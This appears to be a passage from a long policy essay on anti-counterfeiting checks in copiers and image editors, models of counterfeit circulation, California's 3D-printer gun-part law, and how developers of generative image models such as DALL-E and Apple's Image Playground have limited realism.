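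At its peak, Canada's counterfeiting rate was far higher than the US rate, although Canadians could buy the same copiers and image editors as Americans, with the same checks inside. The National Research Council quotes a rate of 5 per million for the US dollar and 1,000 per million for the Canadian dollar. The Canadian figure is higher than the Bank of Canada's own, but whatever the exact number, checks that both countries shared can't explain such a gap. Differences in note design and policing are more likely reasons.

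The number of fakes has recently jumped again, from almost 47,000 in 2024 to just over 143,000 in 2025, according to CTV News, citing the RCMP. The RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* (2026) labels the 2025 data provisional and combines passed notes with seized ones, so a few large raids could account for much of the increase. Shops and banks accepted only 22,478 fakes in 2024, according to the Bank of Canada (2025).

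Counterfeiting has moved in different directions in other countries over the same period. Germany's central bank found about 30,000 fake euro notes in the first half of 2026, a decline according to *Weniger Falschgeld festgestellt* (2026). *Kontanter er populære* (Rønn, 2026) reports that Danish police had more counterfeiting cases in those six months than in all of 2025.

### Why nobody can isolate the effect

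To measure the checks' effect, a researcher would need to compare people whose tools contained them with similar people whose tools didn't. Comparing countries doesn't work, because manufacturers sold the same products almost everywhere. Comparing programs would require a full list of those that contain the CDS, and no such list is public. There is also no public count of blocked attempts. The National Research Council included prevented fakes in its diagram of the counterfeiting system, but called that category "virtual" because it contains no actual notes.

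Comparing fakes of the new $20 bill, which Photoshop blocked, with fakes of the old one, which it opened, would not isolate the effect of the block. The redesign that added the digital watermark also added other security features, and it came with a publicity campaign, after which 85 percent of Americans recognised the new bill's features. Any of these changes could have reduced the number of fakes. The old bill is also a poor baseline because it was still valid, so counterfeiters who couldn't open the new bill in Photoshop could copy the old one instead.

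Australia has come closest to separating the causes of a decline. Its counterfeiting rate fell from 27 per million in 2015 to 9 in 2021, according to Mitchell's *Counterfeiting in Australia*. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* (2022) attributes the decline to fewer cash payments, pandemic lockdowns, a new series of notes and police work, and estimates the size of some of these effects. Its summary doesn't mention copiers or software, but that isn't evidence against the checks. They were in place before the decline began and throughout it, so they could have kept counterfeiting low without causing the fall.

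Arrests also make the figures harder to interpret. In August 2024, Italian police arrested a man in Naples who they believed had made 27 percent of the fake euro notes withdrawn in 2023, Currency News reports. Closing a workshop of that size could explain a fall as large as the one in 2025, though the ECB doesn't make that connection in its announcement.

### Two arguments that go too far

Low counterfeiting rates don't prove that the checks work. The American rate was already about 5 per million in 2002, before the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS) appeared in Photoshop, and the National Research Council gave much of the credit to the Secret Service. Canada had a very high rate despite the same checks.

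A better argument that the checks worked is that the flood of casual counterfeiting the 1993 committee feared did not happen, even though scanners, printers and editing software became far cheaper and better. Judson calculates that losses in fiscal 2023 came to about 30 cents per American. The checks are a reasonable explanation, but so are the notes themselves. The National Research Council observed in 2007 that desktop equipment could not easily reproduce the feel of the paper and the raised ink, or the features that show up against the light.

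Ink-jet fakes prove that the checks never closed off home printing, but they don't prove that the checks failed. Passed notes come only from people who kept going, so the statistics don't count those who gave up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people try to copy a banknote and a check discourages 30,000 of them. The police would see the work of 70,000 counterfeiters, just as they would if 70,000 people had tried and the check had discouraged nobody.

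The figures for copiers hint that a check can make one tool less useful to counterfeiters. The 1993 committee estimated that office copiers produced $6 million to $8 million in fakes in 1992. In fiscal 2005, fakes made by electrophotography, the process used in both copiers and laser printers, came to $2.2 million, although the machines had become much cheaper. But the two figures may not cover quite the same notes, and counterfeiters had a good reason to switch to ink-jet printers anyway. The National Research Council considered ink-jets attractive to every class of counterfeiter because they were cheap and printed fine detail. If the checks did drive people away from copiers, many of them may have just switched to printers at home.

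### Buying fakes instead of making them

Criminologists call it displacement when blocking one way of committing a crime leads people to another. The National Research Council saw a possible example in the printing trade. Desktop equipment was putting small print shops out of business, and the shops were selling their presses for as little as a tenth of the original price. A skilled petty criminal could now afford an offset press, which had no banknote check, and set it up in a garage.

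More recently, people have been able to buy finished notes. Printers in China and Turkey produce "movie money", which looks like real currency apart from a few printed words, and counterfeiters sell it on social media. They may import stick-on holograms separately and add them before selling the notes. Currency News reports that in October 2024 police seized 174 parcels containing fake currency worth more than €14 million, most of it movie-money versions of €20 and €50 notes. Six months earlier, German police had seized more than a million fake $100 notes on their way from Turkey to the United States.

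The trade has also reached Canada. Border officers intercepted two shipments from China addressed to the same place in Glace Bay, Nova Scotia. To Do Canada's *Counterfeit Money Circulating in Canada, Says RCMP* reports that police then searched a home there and found about $70,000 in fake notes along with holographic stickers.

Counterfeiters have also adapted to improved banknotes. In Australia, which has printed its money on plastic since 1992, plastic fakes were rare until 2010. By 2019 they made up more than half of the counterfeits detected and were usually better than the paper ones, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* (2019). Some Canadian counterfeiters cut the transparent windows out of real $5 notes and pasted them onto fake fifties and hundreds, according to Coin World's *Canada's use of polymer for notes thwarts forgers*.

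The checks may have encouraged the trade in finished fakes, since a buyer doesn't need to scan, edit or print anything. But buyers also avoid having to imitate plastic and holograms, so they would have a reason to order fakes even if every copier and image editor accepted banknotes. Buying fakes takes no more skill than using a photocopier, so the same casual offenders can do it. It may also carry less legal risk. Currency News points out that people caught with imported notes are likely to face charges of possessing or passing fakes, which are less serious than charges of making them.

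## Is it better to stop fakes being made or being accepted?

Even people who buy finished fakes have to get somebody to accept them. A central bank can therefore try to stop fakes being accepted as well as being made. In 2007 the National Research Council published a small mathematical model for comparing the two approaches, because its committee needed to judge whether a new banknote feature should mainly be hard to copy or easy to check.

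### From the printer to the bank

The committee traced the dollar value of fake notes from one stage to the next. Counterfeiters print notes and add them to a stockpile, which may be a warehouse or a pocket. The police seize part of it, and counterfeiters try to spend the rest. When an attempt succeeds, the note enters circulation. Its new holder later tries to spend it, usually without knowing it is fake. The note leaves circulation when a recipient spots it, or when it reaches the Federal Reserve, which the committee assumed would catch every fake.

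| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Value of the fakes that counterfeiters produce per year |
| c | Value of the stockpiled fakes that the police seize per year |
| s | Share of attempts to pass a fake that succeed |
| 1 − s | Share of attempts that fail, because the recipient reports the note or keeps it without reporting it |
| θ | Number of times per year that the holder of a circulating fake tries to spend it |
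| β | Yearly rate at which the Federal Reserve removes circulating fakes |
| y | Value of the fakes in circulation once the flows have settled |

The flows settle when as much fake money leaves circulation as enters it. Counterfeiters try to spend ρ − c dollars a year, and s(ρ − c) of that gets into circulation. Fakes leave at a rate of θ(1 − s) through failed attempts to spend them, plus β through the Federal Reserve. Setting the two flows equal gives:

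y = s(ρ − c) / (θ(1 − s) + β)

In its example, the committee assumed that police seize a fixed share of whatever counterfeiters produce. That share is the same for every banknote feature, so a comparison between features depends only on sρ / (θ(1 − s) + β).

The calculation in the National Academies' appendix *An Example Using a Flow Model for Counterfeiting* compares imaginary security features. It sets θ at 50, so that a holder tries to spend a fake about once a week, and β at 10, so that the Federal Reserve would take about five weeks to catch it. Feature A is easy to imitate, but the fakes are easy to spot, so 90 percent of production goes ahead but only 10 percent of attempts to pass a note succeed. Feature B is the reverse, like tiny printing that is hard to copy but that nobody notices in a shop.

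| Feature | ρ | s | Formula | Committee's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: easy to imitate, easy to spot | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 / 55 = 0.0016 | 0.02 |
| B: hard to imitate, hard to spot | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 / 15 = 0.0060 | 0.06 |
| Medium on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 / 35 = 0.0071 | 0.07 |
| Hard to imitate, easy to spot | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 / 55 = 0.0002 | 0.002 |

Apart from rounding, the committee's figures are ten times the formula's, but this factor doesn't affect the comparison. Feature B leaves about three times as many fakes in circulation as Feature A, or 3.7 times before rounding. Adding the two percentages would have given both features the same score.

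The medium feature performs worst, and the committee concluded that, at least in this example, it was better to do one thing well than everything adequately. That result depends heavily on the numbers the committee picked, since half of a half (25%) is far more than a tenth of nine tenths (9%).

### Why the pass rate counts more than once

Another calculation, which is not the committee's, starts from s = 0.9 and ρ = 1, with θ and β as before. The formula gives a stock of fakes of 0.9 / 15, or 0.06. Halving production reduces the stock to 0.03. Cutting the pass rate by a third, to 0.6, reduces it by two thirds, to 0.6 / 30, or 0.02.

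This is because a fake that passes once can pass again. Cutting the pass rate from 0.9 to 0.6 lets a third fewer fakes into circulation, and each one that gets in fools two people on average before it leaves, rather than four. Making fewer fakes reduces only the number that get into circulation.

But the amount of fake money in circulation differs from the amount people lose, because a fake costs its face value only once, to whoever is holding it when somebody spots it. Earlier holders got their money back by spending it. If a fake that fails at the first attempt costs only the counterfeiter, halving production halves the public's losses, while cutting the pass rate from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces them by a third. By this measure, Features A and B are equally good, because the same value of fakes gets into circulation under both.

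The National Research Council wrote that notes made by opportunists rarely pass more than once, and Judson reports, based on Secret Service investigations, that few fakes of any kind last more than a couple of transactions. If a fake passes only once, halving production has the same effect as halving the pass rate. The threefold gap between the two features therefore has little bearing on home-printed notes, the kind that blocks are meant to stop.

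The National Research Council committee warned against using this model to make policy about banknote features before validating it with field data or experiments. The committee had no data to set realistic values for s and ρ. It also assumed that these values stay constant, that different classes of counterfeiter don't affect one another, and that the first attempt to pass a note is as likely to succeed as later ones. But a counterfeiter can choose where to make the first attempt.

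### When counterfeiters and shopkeepers adapt

In the flow model, counterfeiters print the same amount however hard it becomes to pass a note, and cashiers check no more carefully when fakes are common. In *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015), both sides respond to each other. Counterfeiters decide whether to enter the business and how good to make their notes. Better fakes cost more to make but pass more often. Recipients decide how much effort to put into checking a note before they accept it.

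A recipient loses money only if three things happen: somebody hands over a fake, the recipient misses it, and the next person catches it. The recipient's expected cost is therefore:

e + κ(1 − v)δΔ

Here e is the effort of checking, κ is the share of notes that are fake, v is the chance of spotting a fake, δ is the chance that it is caught when the recipient spends it, and Δ is its face value. If nobody else checked, the recipient would lose nothing by accepting a fake, because they could spend it. The more carefully other people check, the more carefully the recipient needs to check. Quercioli and Smith call this the hot potato game.

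New counterfeiters enter the business as long as it is profitable. In the long run, people check just hard enough to wipe out the profit, and fakes are just common enough to make that much checking worthwhile. If checking becomes easier or counterfeiting becomes more expensive, fakes become rarer and cruder, and people put less effort into checking. Easier checking also means that people catch a larger share of the fakes.

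A check inside a copier reduces counterfeiting by making it more expensive. Making notes easier to check also reduces counterfeiting, so this model gives no general reason to prefer easier checking to blocking copies. It does suggest that prevention makes recipients somewhat less vigilant. Harsher penalties, for example, lead to fewer fakes, but recipients catch a smaller share of those that remain.

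The two economists compared their predictions with Secret Service records of about 5.6 million seized and 8.5 million passed notes from 1995 to 2004. As they expected, counterfeiters put more work into valuable notes. In 2004, excluding fakes from Colombia, counterfeiters used digital methods for about 98 percent of the fake $5 notes that were passed, but only 55 percent of the fake $100 notes.

In the three years with data, the Federal Reserve's share of the fakes found was highest for the $1 note and fell with each step up to the $50. This is surprising, because one would expect shops and banks to stop nearly all the crude $1 fakes before they reached the Federal Reserve, and to miss more of the better-made fifties. Quercioli and Smith's explanation is that hardly anyone examines a dollar bill. The pattern did not hold for the $100 note, perhaps because bank staff missed more of the very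 good fakes.

Canada's switch to multicoloured notes in the 1970s made fakes both harder to make and harder to pass. Few counterfeiters had the equipment to print in colour, and a note in the wrong colours stood out at once. The rate of passed fakes fell by 93 to 99 percent from its peak, depending on the denomination, though the drop was temporary. The Canadian figures don't show how much of the drop came from each effect.

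### Crude notes that still pass

In November 2026 the Hanover Volunteer Fire Department said somebody had given it prop money at an event. The bill carried the words "Motion picture purposes" and "In props we trust", according to WPXI's *Local fire department says it was given prop money during event* (2026). Anyone who read the bill would have known it was a prop.

Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, has found many notes like this. Its *Fewer counterfeits in circulation* reports that the fakes people used as payment in the first half of 2026 included notes marked "movie money", "prop copy", "facsimile" or "Geçersiz", which is Turkish for "invalid". These notes imitate no security features. Until recently most of them were tens and twenties, but the Bundesbank's *Loss arising from counterfeits falls significantly* reports that more were fifties in 2025. This is some evidence against the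 economists' assumption that people check more carefully when they have more to lose.

A cashier may also recognise a fake and take it anyway. Judson writes that some American shops can detect counterfeits but tell their staff not to confront customers, because a violent argument would cost far more than the note.

People rarely check their banknotes, though. *Finding counterfeited banknotes* (van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, 2020) reports that most Dutch cashiers decide whether to accept a note within three seconds, and that 70 percent of Dutch people in one survey said they had not consciously checked a note in the previous five years. In one of the paper's experiments, 63 members of the public and 14 central-bank experts saw images of notes, including 20 fakes that had each fooled at least one person in real life. Experts did reasonably well after seeing a note for half a second. The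 public did better than chance but fell short of the study's standard for decent performance. In a second experiment, people could also touch the notes, and they did better, especially when they had more time.

The Dutch central bank's *A counterfeit banknote can be recognised in a second* recommends checking banknotes because even one second of looking and feeling works surprisingly well. But the participants in the study knew that some of the notes were fake. As van der Horst and colleagues acknowledge, asking people whether a banknote is genuine makes them more suspicious than they would be in a shop.

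Suspicion helps people detect fakes. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* (van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, 2021) reports an online experiment in which 422 people saw pictures of banknotes for one second each. Half the notes were always fake, but the researchers told participants to expect a third, a half or two thirds. People detected fakes better when they expected more of them, and when a pink frame drew their eyes to the part that was wrong. Overall performance was still rather poor. In earlier work by the same team, people who were actively looking for fakes and had unlimited time missed about one in five.

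Greater suspicion also leads people to reject more genuine notes. *Strategic Eye Movements are Used to Support Object Authentication* describes a test in which 26 British adults judged £5 notes by sight as quickly as they could. They rejected 65.4 percent of the fakes, but also 14.5 percent of the genuine notes. If shop staff did the same with a million notes, 25 of them fake, they would catch about 16 fakes and refuse about 145,000 good notes. Staff who could feel the paper and see the watermark should do better, but because fakes are so rare, even a low error rate can mean refusing more good notes than fakes, as it can for the detector in an image editor.

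### From banknotes to synthetic media

Synthetic media are pictures, video and sound that software has generated or altered. Someone who believes a synthetic picture and shares it is much like someone who unknowingly spends a fake note, except that the person who spends the note gets their money back, while the person who shares the picture is still deceived.

The number of people deceived therefore matters more for pictures than for money. In the flow model, that number is proportional to y. Features A and B cost the public the same amount, but fakes deceive 3.7 times as many people under B. If the harm from false pictures comes from people believing them, the argument for concentrating on stopping fakes from being accepted is stronger for pictures than for the banknotes it came from.

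Free copying further strengthens the case for stopping acceptance. A banknote can be in only one place, but someone who shares a picture keeps it and can send it to hundreds of others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone who shares a picture shows it to ten new people. If 20 percent of them believe it and share it, each sharer produces two more, and the picture spreads until it runs out of new viewers. If only 8 percent do, each sharer produces 0.8 more on average, and the picture dies out after about five people have shared it. Halving the number of fakes made would not change how far each remaining one spreads. This example assumes that people share pictures because they believe them. Some people share a picture because it is funny or makes them angry, and making fakes less convincing may not stop them.

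Recipients are also less likely to check pictures than banknotes. In the economists' formula, people make an effort to check a note because they could lose its face value, Δ. Somebody who shares a false picture usually has nothing to lose, and when Δ is zero, the best choice is not to check at all. The person in the picture or the wider public is harmed instead. A picture on a screen also lacks the feel of paper, one of the cues that helped people in the Dutch experiments.

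Fraud is an exception. Somebody who gets a call in a relative's cloned voice asking for money has a lot to lose, so they have good reason to hang up and call the relative back. The fraudster needs to fool only that person, so the fake isn't passed on, and halving the number of such calls would prevent as much loss as halving the share that succeed.

Removal works less well for files than for banknotes. A note that the Federal Reserve destroys is gone, but deleting one copy of a picture leaves the others. Websites that screen pictures are more like the machines that check banknotes in shops. Those machines usually return a rejected note to the customer, who can try it elsewhere, so the National Research Council expected them to do little to remove fakes from circulation. A website that refuses to publish a picture likewise leaves the file with the person who tried to upload it.

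A realism limit is built into the tool, like a banknote block, but it mainly affects acceptance. People can still make as many pictures as they like, but viewers are less likely to take them for photographs. Prop money is a reason for caution, since people accept it despite the words printed on it. It keeps the general look of a banknote, and a hurried cashier takes in little more than that. Stylization should be harder to overlook, because a cartoon style changes the general look of the whole picture, and research that van der Horst and colleagues review suggests that people can take in the gist of a scene in about half a second.

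## Who ran the banknote system, and on what authority?

Central banks can put any mark on their notes, but they can't make companies build machines that detect it. They got the banknote checks into printers and image editors by paying for the detector, giving it away and asking manufacturers to include it. In 2004 the European Central Bank (ECB) tried to make this a legal requirement, apparently without success. California has now passed a similar law for 3D printers and gun parts, which also depends on the industry's cooperation.

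### How a study group became a permanent body

The governors of the G10 central banks, who represent eleven countries despite the name, meet at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel. Mitchell writes that these banks set up a Special Study Group on Modern Reproduction Technologies in the early 1990s to investigate colour copiers and scanners. Armand's 1995 letter to Alan Greenspan about Omron's mark almost certainly describes this group's work.

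The governors later set up a working party on personal computers, called Special Studies Group 2. Fraud Intelligence's *Making money*, an early report in the trade press, describes the group's approaches to hardware and software companies. The BIS would not explain the technology, and a spokeswoman said only that it would "interfere with the unauthorised reproduction of banknotes" and refer anyone who tried to copy one to a website. In May 2000 the governors authorised central banks to develop the system and endorsed their approaches to industry, according to BIS's *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors* (2000).

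This effort became the CBCDG. BIS's *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004) officially announced the CDS on 9 March, two months after Photoshop users had discovered it. The group then had 27 members, a chairman from the National Bank of Belgium and a project director from the Bank of Canada. It met once a year at the BIS, which also housed its secretariat. The ECB hosted a technical centre that evaluated new copying equipment and deterrence systems for the group, according to ECB's *Annual Report 2004*.

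The CBCDG now has 36 members, drawn from 35 countries and the ECB. Most of the countries are European. The United States, Japan, Canada and Australia belong, but China, India and Brazil do not.

The governors could tell their own central banks to build a detector, but they had no authority over Adobe or Hewlett-Packard. The group could bind a manufacturer only to the terms of an agreement that the manufacturer chose to sign.

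### What each side contributed

The central banks paid for the system. The Federal Reserve alone allocated $2.9 million to research on deterring counterfeiting in fiscal 2003, Route Fifty reported. The CBCDG and Digimarc renewed their contract two years early, and it now runs to the end of 2029. Central banks put the watermark into their notes and gave manufacturers the software.

The manufacturers contributed their products and put up with some annoyed customers. The BIS said they took part because counterfeit money could harm their customers. Adobe's Kevin Connor made the same argument, writing that a counterfeit note is a hot potato and the person left holding it isn't necessarily the counterfeiter. Quercioli and Smith later used the same image in their economic model.

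Adopting the detector was optional, so Adobe could and did reject versions that blocked too many innocent pictures. The central banks lost no sales when the detector made a mistake, but they had to care about false positives because Adobe could refuse to use it. If the law had required the detector, protecting users from false positives would have been up to whoever wrote the technical standard.

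### The outcry that Adobe expected

Both sides knew that customers would eventually notice. Connor wrote to the Bank of Canada on the night of 7 January 2004, and Foster (2004) passed the message on the next day in *Cat's out of the bag*. The online outcry had begun, Connor wrote, though it had taken "a little longer than I expected". The central banks had given Adobe a communication kit for press inquiries and phone calls, but it contained nothing suitable for an internet forum. Connor therefore drafted his own statement and asked the Bank of Canada whether it was acceptable.

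Foster, who worked at the Federal Reserve, told colleagues that with a few minor edits the draft would be fine and fit the CBCDG's communications policy. She added that events were unfolding "much as we anticipated". The next day the group faxed a communication plan to its member banks. The cover sheet, CBCDG's *Important message* (2004), told the banks' spokespeople to use the prepared answers and fax any potentially urgent news coverage to the chairman.

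Customers had paid $649 for Photoshop CS without knowing about the check. Connor told CBS News that Adobe had left the check out of the instructions at the request of international bankers. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who would later propose robotic voices for AI, praised the technology in CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures* (2004). Gene Spafford, another security expert, said in the same article that Adobe should have notified its customers prominently, and he wondered how closely the company had been able to study code it hadn't written.

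### Lawful copies that the software refuses

People who were allowed to reproduce banknotes had the best reason to complain. Jason Sheldon, a graphic designer, had written permission from the Bank of England to reproduce and use images of its notes for clients and in his own art, but Photoshop CS still stopped him, according to The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (2004).

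According to Adobe's help page, some countries allow people to reproduce banknotes for specific purposes and within certain limits, while others treat any reproduction as a crime. The detector works without information about which country's law applies, what size the user will print or whether the user has permission.

The BIS promised that wherever the software restricted copying, the central bank or another authority would supply approved images for reproduction under its own rules. Connor wrote that customers should tell their central bank if those images weren't good enough.

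This gave designers a way to work, but they now had to apply for something the law already allowed. Americans didn't need anyone's permission to print a one-sided note at half size, yet Photoshop CS sent them to the Bureau of Engraving and Printing for an approved image.

The software was also sometimes less strict than the law, because it opened images of notes that were illegal to copy in colour at full size but lacked the watermark. The detector blocked the notes that central banks had chosen to mark, which only partly matched what the law prohibited.

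### Europe's attempt to make the check compulsory

A few months after the official announcement, the ECB wanted EU-wide legislation that would require manufacturers and importers of PC hardware and software to include the CBCDG's detector in their products, instead of leaving adoption voluntary. The ECB's *Euro banknotes* (2004), an article in its August bulletin, mentions a related public consultation.

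The ECB maintained that its power to issue banknotes included a right to take "all necessary measures" to protect the euro, including against counterfeiting. Even so, it looked to legislation to bind manufacturers and didn't try to order them itself.

In June the British newspaper the Observer made the requirement sound settled, reporting that companies "are to be forced" to add the checks and that draft EU legislation would include the requirement by the end of the year. The journalist Declan McCullagh (2004) reposted the article in *Eurocrats order software to include do-not-copy-currency feature*. He objected that the plan rested on two assumptions that tend not to hold for free software: that people can't modify their own software, and that whoever supplies it is subject to European law.

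The proposal seems to have lapsed. The ECB's annual report for 2004 and its *Annual Report 2005* both cover its work on counterfeit deterrence without mentioning compulsory checks. The ECB's current *Anti-counterfeiting* page says that hardware and software producers adopted the system voluntarily.

By the end of 2005, the case for a law was weaker. The number of fake euro notes had stopped growing, with about 594,000 in 2004 and 582,000 in 2005. More companies were also adopting the checks voluntarily, which the ECB said had significantly increased the technical centre's workload. Either development could explain why the ECB stopped pressing for legislation, though its annual reports don't give a reason.

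In the United States, officials relied on persuasion. The Federal Reserve's January 2004 statement described central banks as "soliciting the support" of the imaging and computer industry. Bradner (2004), in *Cisco next time?*, pointed out that no law had required Adobe to add the check. An older version of CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that some countries were considering legislation, import restrictions or procurement preferences, but it doesn't name them. A procurement preference means a government favours products with the check when it buys equipment, which pressures manufacturers without banning anything.

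### What secrecy achieved and what it cost

Keeping the algorithm secret had some value, because counterfeiters who altered images had to work by trial and error. Concealing which products contained the detector is harder to defend. A counterfeiter could quickly find out by opening a picture of a banknote, so this secrecy mainly kept the information from customers with no interest in making fakes. It may still have given the central banks some time. When Photoshop users complained, Connor could tell them that other companies had already shipped products with the same check. A rival editor from Ulead also blocked images of currency, so angry customers had fewer alternatives.

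The central banks could also have published an overall false-positive rate. Customers could then have judged whether the check was reasonable, while counterfeiters would have learned almost nothing about how to get round the detector. In its answers to the public, the CBCDG also doesn't identify the independent testers behind its assurance about privacy. Adobe could refer complaints about lawful uses to the central banks, which had not sold anyone the software. Responsibility was therefore split between Adobe, which couldn't inspect the detector, and the central banks, which had no direct dealings with the people using it.

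The harm was small because the detector looked for something very specific. Few people need a detailed picture of a banknote, and Connor told CBS News that the average consumer would never encounter the check in daily use. The same secrecy would be much harder to justify for a detector that checked ordinary photographs of people, because far more users would encounter its mistakes and have no simple way to tell whether it was working properly.

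### Why a few companies were enough

The central banks could reach most casual counterfeiters through only the companies behind the best-known products. One printer driver could also catch pictures of banknotes from many programs. According to the Observer, some printers reproduced only about an inch of a banknote and then printed the address of the website with the legal rules.

Large companies were also practical partners. They could sign confidentiality agreements, test each version of the detector and ship it with their next product. A central bank could call them when something went wrong.

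Free software offered none of this. Volunteers in several countries may write a program together, and anyone can publish a changed version. McCullagh gave the example of GIMP, a free alternative to Photoshop. He imagined its programmers adding currency detection as optional code that people could switch off when they built the program from source. A contributor to *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers* said, "A savvy coder will just go in and rip the offending code out."

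The central banks could tolerate this gap because most casual counterfeiters would not build their own image editor. But making the voluntary system compulsory would not have closed it, because a law on manufacturers and importers applies to companies that sell products. It is much less clear whom such a law would apply to when people download a free program from volunteers abroad.

### California's law on 3D printers and gun parts

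3D printers can make gun parts from digital designs. In February 2026, California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2047, a bill to ban the sale of printers that could not recognise such designs and refuse to print them. Washington and Colorado have also worked on measures against printed guns, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*, but California's bill stood out because it would have punished people for bypassing the block.

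The bill changed a great deal in the legislature. The table compares the version that passed the Assembly, as Tom's Hardware described it, with later texts that CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) summarises.

| Provision | Passed by the Assembly | Later version in the Senate | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| State publishes performance standards | By January 2028 | By September 2028 | Within 24 months of finding that an industry standard exists |
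| Manufacturers attest that each model complies | By July 2028 | By March 2029 | Dropped |
| Ban on selling printers without the block | From March 2029 | From December 2029 | Only once there is an industry standard to meet |
| Crime to disable the block in order to make guns | Yes | Yes | Dropped |

The Assembly's version set a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, and a manufacturer that made a false statement about a printer could face prosecution for perjury.

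Opponents doubted that anyone could build the detector. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, called AB 2047 a "phantom regulation" and cited 3D-printing professionals who said the technology did not exist and never could. The NRA-ILA has an interest in defeating gun laws, but other critics made a similar point. Fabbaloo, a 3D-printing news site, argued in *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) that a part's danger depends on its intended use, while software can detect only its shape. It asked how a printer could distinguish a gun barrel from a tube, or a real weapon from a replica.

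The biggest difference from banknotes, which carry a mark made for the detector, is that someone who designs a gun part has no reason to add a signal that would stop it from printing. A detector could compare a file with known gun designs, but it would miss new or altered ones. It could look for gun-like shapes, but then it would also block some plumbing parts and toys. "Cannot be built" is still too strong a claim about every detector, since software can recognise an exact copy of a known file. The objection is much stronger against a detector that has to catch unfamiliar designs while letting nearly all harmless ones through.

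A second dispute concerned firmware, the software inside a printer that controls its motors and heater. Many hobbyists use open-source firmware, which they can read, change and replace. An early version of the bill would have made it a crime to knowingly sell or distribute a modified version of an approved printer, whatever the purpose. Legislators later limited this to people who intended to help others make guns illegally. The California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* lists the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, and several community workshops among the opponents.

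In the final version, the legislature left the first step to ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards. By July 2027, California's Department of Justice must start checking every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking the printing of gun parts. If it finds one, it has 24 months to issue guidance or regulations with minimum performance standards. Once there is a standard for printers, companies may not sell printers that don't meet it. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

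The Senate approved this version 30 to 10 and the Assembly 60 to 18, according to Fabbaloo's *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision* (2026). It became law on 26 September 2026. Everytown, a gun-control group that supported the bill, says in *Leading the Way* that the rules will draw on advice from industry, technical experts and academics, and that manufacturers will have time to adapt before the sales requirement takes effect. If the department finds a standard just before the 2029 deadline and takes the full 24 months, its rules will not arrive until mid-2031.

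The law also has two exceptions that would make sense for banknotes. Printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry don't need the block. People who share digital gun designs only to develop or test blocking technology are protected from civil liability, because nobody can test a detector without examples of what it should catch.

California has formally gone further than the ECB did, because it has a statute, but the statute won't affect sales until ASTM publishes a standard. ASTM's committees include the companies that would have to follow that standard, so manufacturers keep some of the power that Adobe had when it rejected a poor detector. They could use it to insist on a low false-positive rate, or they could let the deadline pass.

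The final law puts its main duty on sellers. Making a gun illegally with a 3D printer remains a crime in California, but the new law does not make removing the block a separate crime. An owner could therefore remove the restriction by installing different firmware, much as a Photoshop user could patch out the banknote detector.

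## How have developers made generative models less realistic, and did they keep to it?

The companies behind the best-known AI products removed their own limits on realism, whereas owners of 3D printers may remove a block themselves. OpenAI asked users of DALL-E 2 not to share realistic faces, then dropped the rule after about two months. In 2024, Apple launched an image generator without a photographic style because it didn't want to make deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) easy, but it added that style in 2026.

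### Where a limit can sit

A developer can limit realism at four points, starting with the training data. A model trained only on drawings has learned little that would help it produce a convincing photograph. Data filtering means leaving out material so that the model never learns to produce it. Developers have mostly used it against sexual images, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 2 and Stability AI for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

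The developer can also train on everything and then adjust the weights, either to push every picture towards a cartoon style or to remove an ability from the model, which researchers call unlearning. A third option is to leave the model alone and alter its output, for example by distorting a finished voice recording with software. Finally, the developer can limit the product's menu to certain styles. A voice service can offer only a fixed set of voices, which makes it harder to imitate a particular person but doesn't make the speech sound less human.

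| Where the limit sits | Who can remove it if the model runs on a company's servers | Who can remove it if the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The company, by training the model further | Anyone able to fine-tune it on photographs |
| Weights | The company, by further training or by restoring an earlier version | Anyone able to fine-tune it |
| Processing after generation | The company, by switching the step off | Anyone who can delete the step from the program |
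| Menu | The company, with an update | Anyone, because the weights work without the menu |

None of the four stops a customer from giving a finished cartoon to a different generator and asking for a photograph.

Companies also add safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists refusals by ChatGPT, software that flags forbidden requests, and blocklists. Users often can't tell which kind of safeguard they have run into. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page mentions "advanced techniques" to prevent photorealistic pictures of real people's faces, which could mean a change to the weights or a filter outside the model.

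### Apple's three styles

Apple unveiled Image Playground in June 2024 with three styles: animation, illustration and sketch, according to PetaPixel's *Apple’s All-New Image Playground Promises More Than Cartoons* (2026). Users typed a description or picked a person from their photo library, and the app drew a picture.

That same month, Apple's executives explained why they had left out a photographic style. John Giannandrea, who ran Apple's AI work, said "You don't want to make it easy to make deepfakes", according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence keeps AI-generated images playful to avoid deepfake risks*. He added that there was "no reason to do that in the first version", since people had many other tools for realistic pictures. Craig Federighi, the head of software, said Apple didn't want anyone to be confused about whether a picture was real.

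Apple's customers lost little, because they could get realistic pictures from the other tools Giannandrea mentioned, but so could anyone who wanted to make a deepfake. By saying "first version", he also left Apple free to change its mind.

Federighi gave a broader reason in October, when he told the Wall Street Journal that Apple wanted to "purvey accurate information, not fantasy". PetaPixel's *Apple Wants to Keep Smartphone Photos True to Real Life* (2024) reports that Apple had argued internally about whether to let people remove even a stray water bottle from a photo. Apple decided to allow this and record the change in the file's metadata. Google and Samsung already let customers add generated objects to photos.

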